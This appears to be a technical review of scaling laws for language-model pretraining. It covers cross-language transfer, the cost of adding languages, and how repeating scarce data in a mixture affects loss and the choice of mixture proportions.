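The first term covers text in the target language, t. The next three cover the languages that most often appear alongside it in the training mixtures, and the last covers all the others together. Each τ is the value of a token from another language relative to one in the target language, so if τ is 0.05, 20 tokens count as one. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) similarly adjusts the effective amount of data for transfer between pairs of programming languages.

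The function S discounts repeated text. If T is the number of tokens processed from a source and r = T/U is the number of repetitions, then

S(T; U) = T, when r is at most 1

S(T; U) = U [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(r−1)))/λ], when r is above 1

The first pass over the data counts in full, and each later pass counts for less. The total never exceeds U(1 + 1/λ), however long training continues. The coefficient λ is the same for every source.

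In the earlier example, a model trains on 20 billion tokens, 10% of them drawn from 100 million tokens of Swahili. Suppose λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.05 for English. The 20 passes over Swahili count as 0.95 billion tokens, and the 18 billion English tokens count as 0.90 billion, for a total of 1.85 billion. If Swahili's share rises to 50%, the model makes 100 passes over it, which count as 1.10 billion tokens. The 10 billion English tokens count as 0.50 billion, so the total falls to 1.60 billion.

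The law therefore predicts a higher Swahili loss when Swahili's share is 50% than when it is 10%, even though the law has no overfitting term. The entire increase comes from training on less English text. If English text didn't help with Swahili, the predicted loss would keep falling slightly as Swahili's share grew, no matter how often the Swahili text was repeated.

### The transfer matrix

To measure how languages affect each other, Longpre and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of a target language and recorded its loss. They trained another model of the same size on equal parts of the target and a second language, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach that loss. The transfer score is

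score = 2 − (tokens needed by the two-language model) / (42 billion)

A score of 0 means the model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. A score of 1 means text in the second language was as useful as text in the target. A negative score means the second language interfered with the target. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) compares whole mixtures in a similar way, using the number of tokens a single-language model would need to reach the same loss.

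The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. By our calculation, these averages correspond to 94 and 100 billion tokens instead of 84 billion. Most pairs therefore interfere with each other, although closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese help each other. Competition for capacity probably explains part of the interference, because the two-language model has no extra parameters. Scores were higher in larger models, and the negative ones moved closer to zero.

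The full 38-by-38 matrix has 1,444 entries, but Longpre and colleagues measured only about 90 of them directly, all for pairs among ten languages. They estimated the rest from an experiment that needed less compute, in which they trained a multilingual model further on one language and recorded how its losses on the others changed. They then converted those changes into transfer scores with a statistical model, which had an R-squared of 0.85 on measured pairs left out of its fit.

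Those ten languages all have moderate or large amounts of text, so this check provides little evidence about languages with scarce text. A developer would need to measure directly whether Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language before relying on that finding.

English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 targets in the main version of the matrix, and French for 16. A language that helps another isn't necessarily helped by it in return. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11, although related languages with the same script tended to have similar scores both ways.

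### Predictions on held-out runs

Longpre and colleagues repeated the fit several times, leaving out a different kind of run each time. The table gives R-squared on the omitted runs, averaged over eight languages.

| Law | Random 20% | Model size | Training tokens | Compute | New mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law, target-language data only | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
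| ATLAS, target-language data only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, all other languages grouped together | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, full law | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The token and compute tests held out the longest runs and those that used the most compute. The model-size test held out the models with 660 million and 8 billion parameters, so it partly tests interpolation.

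Nearly all the improvement on larger models comes from accounting for other languages at all. Separate coefficients for particular languages matter only for new mixtures, where they raise R-squared from 0.66 to 0.82. The new mixtures also test whether the law extends to different numbers of languages, since they had between 4 and 50, while the fitted runs had one, two or the full set of more than 400.

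The full law still does worst on new mixtures, which are what a developer choosing proportions most needs to predict. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to He and colleagues, who designed their law to predict the average loss of a language family, whereas here it was tested on single languages.

### The cost of adding languages

For the number of languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted a simpler law to mixtures that give every language the same share. Each language then has D/K tokens:

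L = E + A K^φ/N^α + B K^ψ/(D/K)^β

The exponent φ describes how quickly the need for capacity grows with K, and ψ describes how extra languages change the value of each language's own data. The fitted values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Doubling K while keeping N and the tokens per language constant therefore raises the capacity term by 8%, because the model has less capacity for each language. It also lowers the data term by 3%, because the model learns more from each language's text.

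If the total budget D also stays constant, doubling K halves each language's tokens. The published results imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. With those values, we calculate that doubling K raises both terms, and so the whole reducible loss, by about 8%.

To keep the loss steady when K grows by a factor m, a developer can hold each term constant:

- Model size N grows by m^(φ/α).
- Tokens per language change by m^(ψ/β).
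- The total budget D grows by m^(1 + ψ/β).

These multipliers keep the predicted loss constant from any starting point. They also do so with the least compute if the original model had the best balance of size and data for its compute. A January 2026 summary of *ATLAS* gives the figures for doubling K, and the paper gives those for quadrupling it. We calculated the last row and the compute column.

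| Growth in languages | Model size | Total tokens | Tokens per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 0.83 times | 1.96 times |
| 4 times | 1.40 times | 2.74 times | 0.68 times | 3.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.75 times | 5.3 times | 0.53 times | 9.3 times |

Suppose a well-balanced model has 2 billion parameters and trains on 100 billion tokens in 25 languages, or 4 billion per language. To cover 50 languages at the same loss, the developer would need about 2.4 billion parameters and 166 billion tokens, or 3.3 billion per language.

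The exact combination of model size and training tokens matters little. By our calculation, keeping the model at 2 billion parameters and training on 198 billion tokens would give the same loss for 1.98 times the original compute. Keeping the data at 100 billion tokens is less efficient, because the model would need about 4.3 billion parameters. Most of the extra compute needed to add languages therefore goes to training on their text.

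This suggests that languages share most of a model's capacity. If each language used a separate part of the model, doubling K would require doubling N, not multiplying it by 1.18. In the terms used for translation, we calculate that each of 50 equally sampled languages has an effective capacity of about 39% of the model, compared with 2% under the rule f(p) = p. In theory, the need for capacity could grow even more slowly. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages.

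The evidence for the law comes from 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages and from runs on one and two languages. Its R-squared was at least 0.87, but this measures the law's fit, not how well it predicts held-out runs. There was only one mixture for each language count from 12 up, so the effect of having more languages is hard to separate from the effect of which languages were included. The law also ignores repetition, although sampling all languages equally would soon exhaust the text of the scarcest ones.

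### More languages at a fixed share

When languages are sampled equally, changing their number, K, also changes each language's share. Foroutan and colleagues separated the two by keeping English at 40% of 100 billion tokens while increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400. In models with 3 billion parameters, the English loss was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 other languages when those languages kept their natural proportions. With temperature sampling, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

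Adding hundreds of languages did not measurably harm performance on English when most of them were a tiny part of the data. Giving them more weight raised the English loss by 1.2%. English was an easy case because it had 40 billion tokens of its own and so had little need for data in other languages.

### Whether the two studies conflict

He et al. grouped languages because they expected related ones to help each other, as Spanish might help Catalan, so they don't claim that individual languages are independent. The transfer matrix also shows that related languages help each other more. The two papers differ on transfer between families, where *ATLAS* found that sharing a script matters even more than sharing a family.

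In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by keeping Chinese at 5% of the training data and varying the split between Japanese and Spanish. Neither language is related to Chinese, but Japanese shares many written words with it. The Chinese loss changed with the split, and the change was systematic, because a law that included transfer between languages reached an R-squared of 0.931. The family law scored zero or less, but that doesn't show the effect was large, since a law that predicts no change can never score above zero, however small the change is.

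That law replaces p in He and colleagues' formula with a weighted sum of all the languages' shares. The weights come from small models and measure how much each language lowers the loss on the target, averaged over different combinations of the other languages.

The amount of data can explain why one experiment found independence and another didn't. Suppose a token of one language is worth 5% of a target token and a token of another is worth nothing. Replacing 10 billion tokens of the second language with 10 billion of the first adds the equivalent of 0.5 billion target tokens. This doubles the data for a language with only 0.5 billion tokens, but adds just 5% for a family with 10 billion, where the effect on the loss would be hard to see. Family independence is therefore a reasonable approximation for large groups with plenty of text, but a poor one for a single language with a small share.

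The laws conflict about very large models. Under the law of He and colleagues, halving a family's share raises its floor, the lowest loss it can reach. For Romance, once the loss is within about 5.6% of the floor, no increase in N or D can make up for a halved share. In *ATLAS*, a larger model and more data can always compensate. Neither study measured the floor well enough to show which law is right. He and colleagues' fitted E is 0.001 for both Slavic and Indic, which would make text in those families almost perfectly predictable.

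The family law and *ATLAS* both did worse than equal shares when Cao and colleagues used them to choose proportions for ten languages. They trained a model with 243 million parameters on each recommended mixture and added up the ten losses. The total was 24.44 for equal shares, 24.75 for the family law, 25.35 for *ATLAS* and 24.11 for Cao and colleagues' own law. They fitted all the laws themselves, and six of their eight families contained only one language, whereas He and colleagues intended the family law for large groups. English made up only 1.5% of the *ATLAS* mixture, although it was one of the most helpful languages in the transfer matrix.

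## Scarce data repeated inside a mixture

A developer with 100 million tokens of Swahili and unlimited English has to decide how often to repeat the Swahili. To study this decision, Sedova and colleagues ran more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce source with an abundant one they never repeated, and measured the loss on the scarce source. The scarce sources were German, French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and web text selected for quality.

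The models had 101 to 805 million parameters. Sedova and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so they could read the loss at many repetition counts, r, from a single run.

### When overfitting starts

When German made up a large share of the mixture, the German loss fell and then rose. More unique German text delayed the rise. Sedova and colleagues found that r predicted when the rise began much better than German's share did.

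The r that gave the lowest loss grew with the training budget, reaching 15 to 20 in the language experiments. At a given budget, this r was lower for larger models, which overfitted sooner but still reached lower losses.

In Sedova and colleagues' experiments with two scarce sources, the best r was about 30 for the smallest datasets and below 7 for datasets 25 times as large. Part of that difference arises because a budget of 30 billion tokens can cover the larger datasets, which total 3 billion tokens, only ten times. If the best r also depends on the budget, the model and the dataset, their claim that r alone determines when overfitting starts is too strong.

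*Repetition Mismatch* found that r mattered for PubMed abstracts as well as Wikipedia articles. For its largest model, a short trial's estimate of the best share of abstracts was off by 70 percentage points, but by only 15 when the trial kept r the same as in the full run.

Developers can sometimes avoid repetition by filtering text less strictly. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and trained on different selections. After 30 billion tokens, the top 1% gave a loss of 2.80, while pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles gave 2.33. The broader selection did better because it needed less repetition. When they cut every selection to about the same size, the strictest one did best.

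### The rule of about four passes

Developers often limit themselves to about four passes over a dataset. This rule comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models. Their main experiments compared training on repeated text from a single web source with training on fresh text at the same compute. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

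Sedova and colleagues contrast this with their own 15 to 20 passes, but the two figures come from different comparisons. Up to about four passes, repeated text is almost as good as fresh text from the same source. At 15 to 20 passes, adding fresh English works better than repeating the German again.

Single-source training can also benefit from far more than four passes. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest losses at roughly 20 to 60 passes. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) repeated 1 billion tokens and found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Mixing therefore can't explain the entire difference between 4 and 20 passes.

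### What the abundant source adds

A better test is to train a model on the same scarce text with and without an abundant source. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (*Mix, Don't Tune*, 2026) did this in about 1,000 runs with 200 million tokens of Arabic. They also tried the main alternative, tuning the learning rate and weight decay. Weight decay keeps a model's parameters small, which makes memorisation harder.

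The table shows how much each method reduces Arabic loss. The last column shows how much unique Arabic data a model trained only on Arabic would need to match the mixture, as a multiple of the 200 million tokens.

| Parameters | Reduction from adding English | Reduction from tuning alone | Best Arabic share | Equivalent unique Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 5.7% | 1.2% | 33% | 2.1 times |
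| 600 million | 8.7% | 0.9% | 14% | 2.6 times |
| 1.43 billion | 12.9% | 3.1% | 10% | 3.2 times |

English helped more as models grew, which fits the explanation that it limits overfitting. The smallest model Jeha and colleagues tested, with 154 million parameters, did best on Arabic alone, after 69 passes. When Sedova and colleagues used about 60 billion tokens of German, enough to avoid any repetition, a larger German share always gave a lower German loss. English was therefore useful only when German was scarce.

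The gains in the table required extra compute. By our calculation, the models trained only on Arabic processed at most 20 billion tokens, while the largest mixture runs processed 97 billion. But more passes over the Arabic would not have helped models that were already overfitting.

Loss, and therefore a law fitted to it, may also understate the value of mixing. The largest model trained on the mixture matched the loss of an Arabic-only model with 3.2 times as much unique Arabic text, but on science questions translated into Arabic, it matched one with 8 times as much. Jeha and colleagues suggest that English supplies facts missing from the small Arabic dataset.

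### Why studies disagree about larger models

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion about model size. They mixed web text with code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text, and found that the best r rose slightly as models grew. The best r was about 5 for mathematics and lower for the other three, all much lower than in the language experiments.

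Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more training tokens and more unique text, while Sedova and colleagues kept the amount of unique text fixed. Chai and Xiong found that, in single-source training, the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra passes divided by the unique tokens per parameter. Each repetition therefore harms larger models more when the dataset stays the same size, as it does for a developer who can't get more Swahili text, but not when the dataset grows with the model.

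The amount of unique text may also explain why Li and colleagues found a lower best r. Their unique text made up 2.5% to 10% of the training budget, so five passes took up 12.5% to 50% of the run. In the German experiments, by our calculation, unique text made up as little as 0.1% of the budget, and at that fraction 20 passes left 98% of the run for English. Li and colleagues found that the amount of unique text hardly affected the best r, but they varied its fraction of the budget only fourfold.

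In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained 520-million-parameter models with 80% of the training tokens drawn from a scarce source of 100 million tokens. Among the pass counts they tried, 8 was best for medical abstracts and 12 for legal cases. Sedova and colleagues' German model of similar size did best with about 20 passes when the scarce source's share was 1.9%. The sources and training methods differ, but the comparison fits the idea that a model tolerates more repetition when it sees more fresh text between passes.

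The best amount of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Across the four domains Li and colleagues studied, the best r had a correlation of −0.94 with the lowest loss achieved, so models benefited from more repetition of text that was easier to predict. With only four domains, this is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to assume that the best number of passes for German text also suits medical text.

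### The falling value of a repeated token

To include repetition in a scaling law, Muennighoff and colleagues replace the number of tokens processed with an effective amount of data. They assume that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If the loss per pass is δ, the passes add up to

U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + …

They approximate this sum with a smooth curve. For r passes over U unique tokens, the effective data is

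U_eff = U [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))], where r₁ = (1 − δ)/δ

*ATLAS* applies the same discount to repeated text, but uses 1/λ where this formula has r₁. A larger r₁ means repetition loses its value more slowly.

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated r₁ at 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. For illustration, suppose r₁ is 15 and U is 100 million tokens.

- After 4 passes, U_eff is 100 million × [1 + 15(1 − e^(−0.2))], or 372 million tokens. The 400 million tokens processed are worth 93% as much as fresh ones.
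- After 40 passes, it is 100 million × [1 + 15(1 − e^(−2.6))], or 1.49 billion. The 4 billion tokens processed are worth only 37% as much as fresh ones, and another pass adds about 7% of the value of the first.

The curve levels off but never turns down, so it can't represent harm from too many passes over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they removed runs that showed such harm before fitting the curve. The full law had an R-squared of 0.78 on the remaining 182 runs.

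### Adding the abundant source

Sedova and colleagues apply the discount only to the scarce source. The abundant source never repeats, so its tokens count in full. The total effective data is

D_eff = (1 − p)D + τU_eff

where p is the share of the scarce source and τ is the value of one of its fresh tokens relative to a token of the abundant source. The loss on the scarce source is then

L = E + A/D_eff^a + gp

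The last term is a penalty proportional to the share. The law has six coefficients (E, A, a, g, r₁ and τ) and applies to one model size, provided training covers the scarce source at least once.

In the running example, D is 20 billion tokens and U is 100 million tokens of Swahili. We calculated the table with r₁ = 15 and τ = 20, so one English token is worth 5% of a fresh Swahili token, as in the earlier *ATLAS* example.

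| Swahili share | Passes | Effective Swahili, U_eff | English tokens | Total, D_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 0.37 billion | 19.6 billion | 27.0 billion |
| 20% | 40 | 1.49 billion | 16 billion | 45.8 billion |
| 50% | 100 | 1.60 billion | 10 billion | 42.0 billion |

As in the *ATLAS* example, the total eventually falls because a larger Swahili share leaves less English. It is greatest when one more repeated Swahili token is worth exactly as much as the English token it replaces. By our calculation, this happens at

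r = 1 + r₁ ln τ

or about 46 passes in the example. Neither U nor D appears in this expression, which makes r the natural quantity for describing the best mixture.

The penalty gp lowers the best r below this value and allows it to grow with the budget. Twenty passes over the Swahili take up 20% of a 10-billion-token run but only 2% of a 100-billion-token run, so the same repetition incurs a tenth of the penalty. We calculate that the best r rises only while D_eff is more than 1 + a times D. In longer runs it falls, because extra Swahili is worth less once the model has seen a great deal of English.

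### Adding model size

To cover several model sizes, Sedova and colleagues add two more effects:

L = E + C/N^b + B N^d/D_eff^a + gp

The term C/N^b represents the usual benefit of a larger model. The factor N^d, with d above 0, means that a shortage of data raises the loss more for larger models. This version has nine coefficients.

The factor N^d is meant to represent the faster overfitting of larger models. At a fixed budget, a larger N gives more weight to the data term and leaves the penalty gp unchanged. By our calculation, if g is positive, the best share and the best r must then rise with model size, but Sedova and colleagues observed that both fall. To match their finding, the formula would need r₁ or the penalty to depend on N.

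### Predicting longer runs and larger models

Sedova and colleagues fitted the six-coefficient law to the first half of each run and tested how well it predicted the second half. They fitted the nine-coefficient version to the smaller models and tested it on the largest. The table gives R-squared on the held-out losses, weighted towards runs with many repetitions and a large share of the scarce source.

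They compared the law with three others. The first counts repeated tokens as new. The second, called utility decay, shrinks the exponent on the data with repetition. The third treats the whole mixture as a single dataset.

| Test | Sedova and colleagues | Repeats count as fresh | Utility decay | Single dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training, German | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.72 | −40.7 |
| Longer training, mathematics | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.55 | −0.49 |
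| Longer training, quality | 0.71 | 0.14 | −0.64 | −2.19 |
| Longer training, Wikipedia and papers | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 | −1.16 |
| Largest model, German | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 | −0.23 |
| Largest model, mathematics | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 | −0.77 |

The single-dataset law fails because averaging repetition over the whole mixture understates how often the scarce data is repeated. In the running example, training makes 20 passes over the Swahili data but averages only 1.1 passes over the whole mixture.

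Discounting repeated tokens clearly improves the predictions for longer training on German, mathematics and quality-filtered text, but the way the observations are weighted exaggerates the improvement. When Sedova and colleagues weighted every German observation equally, R-squared was 0.90 for their law and 0.85 for the law that treats repeated tokens as new.

For larger models, the law has at most a small advantage in every case. On French, it scored 0.93 and its closest competitor scored 0.87. On Swahili, it scored 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 of utility decay. The extrapolations are short, since the held-out models were only about 1.5 times as large as the largest ones in the fit. It is unknown whether the coefficients apply to models with many billions of parameters.

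### The cost of following the law's mixture

For a developer, the accuracy of the recommended share matters more than the law's R-squared. In the tests of longer training, the recommended share was typically off by a factor of 1.2 for German, 1.3 for mathematics and Wikipedia, and 3 for quality-filtered text. We calculated these factors from the published logarithms.

Sedova and colleagues also measured how much compute such errors waste. If a run of 10 billion tokens with the recommended share reaches a loss that the best share would have reached after 7.4 billion, the waste is 26%. For their law, the median waste was 26%, the mean was 34%, and in the worst tenth of cases it was at least 76%. The median waste was 31% for utility decay, 47% for the single-dataset law and 88% for the law that counts repeats as fresh.

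A law can therefore predict losses well and still yield a mixture that needs more compute than necessary. When a loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The clearest example is the law that counts repeated data as fresh. It had the second-best R-squared for German but gave by far the worst mixtures, because nothing in it limits repetition.

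For the largest models, following the nine-coefficient law wasted 58% of the compute on German and 24% on mathematics. On French and Swahili, every law wasted at least 94%. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which counts any recommendation outside the tested range of shares as wasting all the compute. The German result may also reflect the law's mistaken prediction that larger models should repeat more. The evidence so far supports using the law to extend a run at a known model size more than using it to choose a mixture for a larger model.

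### Two scarce sources at once

Most mixtures have more than one scarce source. Sedova and colleagues studied this case by mixing Wikipedia and scientific papers with abundant web text, in models with 101 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. They first fixed the ratio of the two scarce sources to match their sizes and searched for the best total share.

They then used the law for a single scarce source to choose r separately for each scarce source. This gave 35 passes over Wikipedia and 17 over the papers. A model trained with those numbers of passes had a lower average loss than the best proportional mixture, but a higher average loss than two separate models, each trained on web text and one of the scarce sources.

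This suggests that a developer can choose r for each scarce source independently, without training on every combination. But the evidence is a single successful mixture, and it beat only the best mixture with proportional shares, so a better one may exist. Choosing each r separately also ignores that every scarce source reduces the abundant source's share of the mixture, which would fall to zero with ten scarce sources at 10% each.

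*Repetition Mismatch* also tested two scarce sources, PubMed abstracts and Wikipedia articles, mixed with web text. For a model with 757 million parameters, short trials at two lengths were enough to find the best mixture when r was the same as in the full run. This supports using r for several sources at once, without relying on any particular formula.

### Why the predicted loss can't rise

Suppose the developer keeps Swahili at 20% and simply trains for longer. The penalty gp stays the same, so only D_eff can change the predicted loss. Wang and Kanamori point out that it always grows. By our calculation, each extra training token adds

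(1 − p) + τp e^(−(r−1)/r₁)

to D_eff. The first part is fresh English, and the second is repeated Swahili, whose value shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. In the example, doubling the budget from 20 to 40 billion tokens raises the number of passes from 40 to 80 and D_eff from 45.8 to 63.8 billion. The law therefore predicts a lower Swahili loss, however badly the model has overfitted.

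This contradicts the rising loss curves that motivated the law. Wang and Kanamori measured the same kind of rise in separate runs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. When 80% of the training tokens came from a scarce collection of mathematical and scientific text, their 520-million-parameter model had a loss 0.52 higher after 16 passes over that collection than after 8, despite training on twice as many tokens. A second set of runs with new random seeds gave almost the same difference.

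Chai and Xiong found the corresponding problem in single-source training. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass. This should not happen if repeated tokens can never have negative value.

The penalty gp doesn't solve the problem because it depends on the share, not on r. At a 20% share, the penalty is the same for 50 million tokens of Swahili as for 1 billion, and the same after one pass as after 80. It probably accounts for some of the harm from overfitting in the fitted runs, where large shares often meant heavy repetition. To reproduce the rise, a law needs a penalty that grows with repetition, as in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, or at least one that depends on the amount of unique data, as in the Double Power Law.

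A developer can still use the law to choose a good share for a fixed budget, because that means comparing runs of equal length. The law can't be used to decide when to stop training. Someone who followed it at a 20% share would keep training long after the Swahili loss had begun to rise.

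## Predicting overfitting from small experiments

Unlike the law of Sedova and colleagues, the train-test gap law (2026) can predict a loss that rises with longer training. It splits the loss on held-out text from a scarce source into the training loss on that source, which keeps falling as the model memorises the training text, and the gap between the two losses, which keeps growing.

### Two power laws with opposite exponents

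The law's developers fit each part as a power of the training budget, D:

training loss = C(p) + A D^(−a(p))

gap = G(p) D^(h(p))

L = C(p) + A D^(−a(p)) + G(p) D^(h(p))

Here p is the share of the scarce source, and only A is the same at every share. Each exponent is an average of two constants, weighted by the shares of scarce and general text:

a(p) = p a_s + (1 − p) a_g

h(p) = p h_s + (1 − p) h_g

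The constant a_s is larger than a_g, because the scarce text lowers its own training loss faster than general text does. In the gap, h_s is positive and h_g is negative, so a larger share of scarce text makes the model overfit faster. The remaining two functions are

G(p) = c₁ p^(c₂) e^(c₃p)

C(p) = k₀ − k₁ ln(p + k₂) − k₃ p

The developers chose these two shapes to fit the data, not from theory. They first fitted separate values of G and C at each share, then looked for curves that passed near those values. By our count, the law has 12 coefficients for one scarce source and one model size.

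### Where the loss turns

Early in training, the falling term dominates. Later, the growing gap does, which makes the test loss U-shaped. The minimum is where the two rates of change cancel:

−aA D^(−a−1) + hG D^(h−1) = 0

Solving for D gives

D* = [aA/(hG)]^(1/(a+h))

For example, if a is 0.2, A is 1, h is 0.8 and G is 0.005, with D in billions of tokens, then D* is 0.2/0.004, or 50 billion tokens.

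| Training budget | Training loss above C | Gap | Test loss above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| 50 billion | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| 200 billion | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

At the minimum, the gap is always a/h times the amount by which the training loss exceeds C. In this example, a/h is one quarter. If the share is so small that h(p) is negative, the gap shrinks with training and the law predicts no turning point.

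The formula for D* gives the best training length for a chosen share, but developers usually need the best share for a fixed budget. That share has no simple formula because p appears in both exponents, but calculating the predicted loss at many shares to find it takes almost no time.

### The pilot runs and what they predicted

The law's developers trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of general text. They replaced 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of that text with a collection of about 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5%, a model trained on the full 200 billion tokens went through the collection about 33 times. They then finetuned each model, training it further on the collection alone until the held-out loss stopped falling.

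For the first forecast, the developers fitted the law to the music runs with shares up to 5% and predicted the whole loss curve at 10%. The predicted curve closely followed the measured one and began to rise at about 70 billion tokens. By our calculation, that is 23 passes through the music data, not far above the 15 to 20 that Sedova and colleagues found best for languages. The developers also describe the 10% run as starting to get worse at about 50 billion tokens, or 17 passes, so it is uncertain even from the measurements when the loss began to rise.

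The second forecast was for the loss after finetuning. The improvement from finetuning also followed a power law in D, so they subtracted it from the predicted pretraining loss. Using runs of up to 120 billion tokens, they predicted that a 2% share would overtake a 5% share at about 280 billion, which matched the results of longer runs. The evidence for each forecast is a plot without an average error, so it's hard to compare the law's accuracy with that of other laws.

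There were few pilots, but they used the same model size as the forecasts. The first forecast extrapolated from them only in share, and the second extended the token budget by a factor of 2.3. By our calculation, training at five shares (including zero) for 120 billion tokens each takes about twice as many tokens as the 280-billion-token run.

The law also omits the amount of unique data, U. In separate experiments with 3 million and 30 million tokens of music, heavy repetition made early mixing less useful in long runs, and sometimes harmful. A developer with a collection of a different size would therefore need to run new pilot experiments.

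### A penalty that depends on data and model size

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* includes U and N in its penalty for repetition, though only for models trained on a single source:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P(r − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

The first three terms are the standard law, with repeated tokens counted as new. The last term is zero after one pass and grows with model size. The fitted δ is above 1, so each extra pass does more harm than the one before. In the train-test gap law, by contrast, h stays below 1 at every share up to 10%, so doubling the amount of training less than doubles the gap.

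The two results are compatible because the penalty is the extra loss compared with training on the same number of fresh tokens, while the gap is the difference from the training loss, which memorisation lowers. The gap law also describes a mixture, where plenty of general text separates one pass from the next.

The penalty did well in a test outside its fitted range. The largest model in the fit had 1 billion parameters, but for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the law's predicted optimum was a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes over the data. That setup reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the optimum predicted by the law of Muennighoff and colleagues, a 950-million-parameter model trained for seven passes.

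### Why a short trial misleads

Instead of fitting a scaling law, many developers test mixtures in short runs and use the best one in the full run. When data is scarce, this can lead them to choose a bad mixture, because shortening the run reduces D but not U, which lowers r.

In the Swahili example, the full run has 20 billion tokens. The table compares it with two trials, each one-hundredth as long, one using all the Swahili text and the other using 1% of it.

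| | Full run | Trial with all the text | Trial with 1% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget, D | 20 billion | 200 million | 200 million |
| Unique Swahili, U | 100 million | 100 million | 1 million |
| Passes at a 10% share | 20 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Passes at a 50% share | 100 | 1 | 100 |

If the trial can draw on all the Swahili text, it repeats none of it at any Swahili share up to 50%. The trial therefore can't show the overfitting that would occur in the full run, so a mixture chosen from its results contains too much Swahili.

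The next table shows this effect for the largest model in *Repetition Mismatch*, which has 1.17 billion parameters. WikiText is the collection of Wikipedia articles that the paper uses. We calculated the number of passes. In the last column, the trials use proportionally less WikiText, so r at each share is the same as in the full run.

| Training tokens | Best share, all WikiText | Passes | Best share, matched r |
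|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

The shortest ordinary trial puts pure WikiText first. In the full run, that would mean 32 passes.

Repetition can also reverse the ranking of methods for choosing mixtures. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, compared nine methods in runs of 14 to 110 billion tokens, first with all the data and then with each dataset cut so that it repeated as often as it would in a run of 1.6 trillion tokens. Mixtures close to equal shares did well with all the data but poorly with the cut datasets, while mixtures close to the datasets' natural proportions did the opposite. Equal sampling gives Wikipedia a share of roughly 6%, which by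 our calculation means about 1.8 passes through the full dataset in the 110-billion-token run but 26 in a run of 1.6 trillion tokens.

### Matching the number of passes

The correction is to shrink the scarce dataset by the same factor as the run. For a trial one-sixteenth as long, *Repetition Mismatch* keeps only the first sixteenth of the scarce source's documents:

r = p(D/16) / (U/16) = pD/U

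It also tests trials of an eighth, a quarter and half the full length.

The idea slightly predates *Repetition Mismatch*. Held and colleagues cut their datasets in the same way, and *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a large commercial language model, describes a similar procedure for trials of 40 billion tokens. It says matched trials agreed better with much larger runs, but gives no figures. *Repetition Mismatch* isolates the effect by running the same search with and without the correction.

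The table shows how many percentage points the best share in the shortest trial was from the best share in the full run. PubMed is a collection of biomedical abstracts.

| Parameters | WikiText, ordinary | WikiText, matched | PubMed, ordinary | PubMed, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 | 55 | 30 | 50 |
| 124 million | 65 | 20 | 65 | 20 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 | 75 | 10 |
| 757 million | 75 | 5 | 65 | 10 |
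| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 | 70 | 15 |

Matching helps every model except the smallest. That model does best with about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run and has too little text in the trial.

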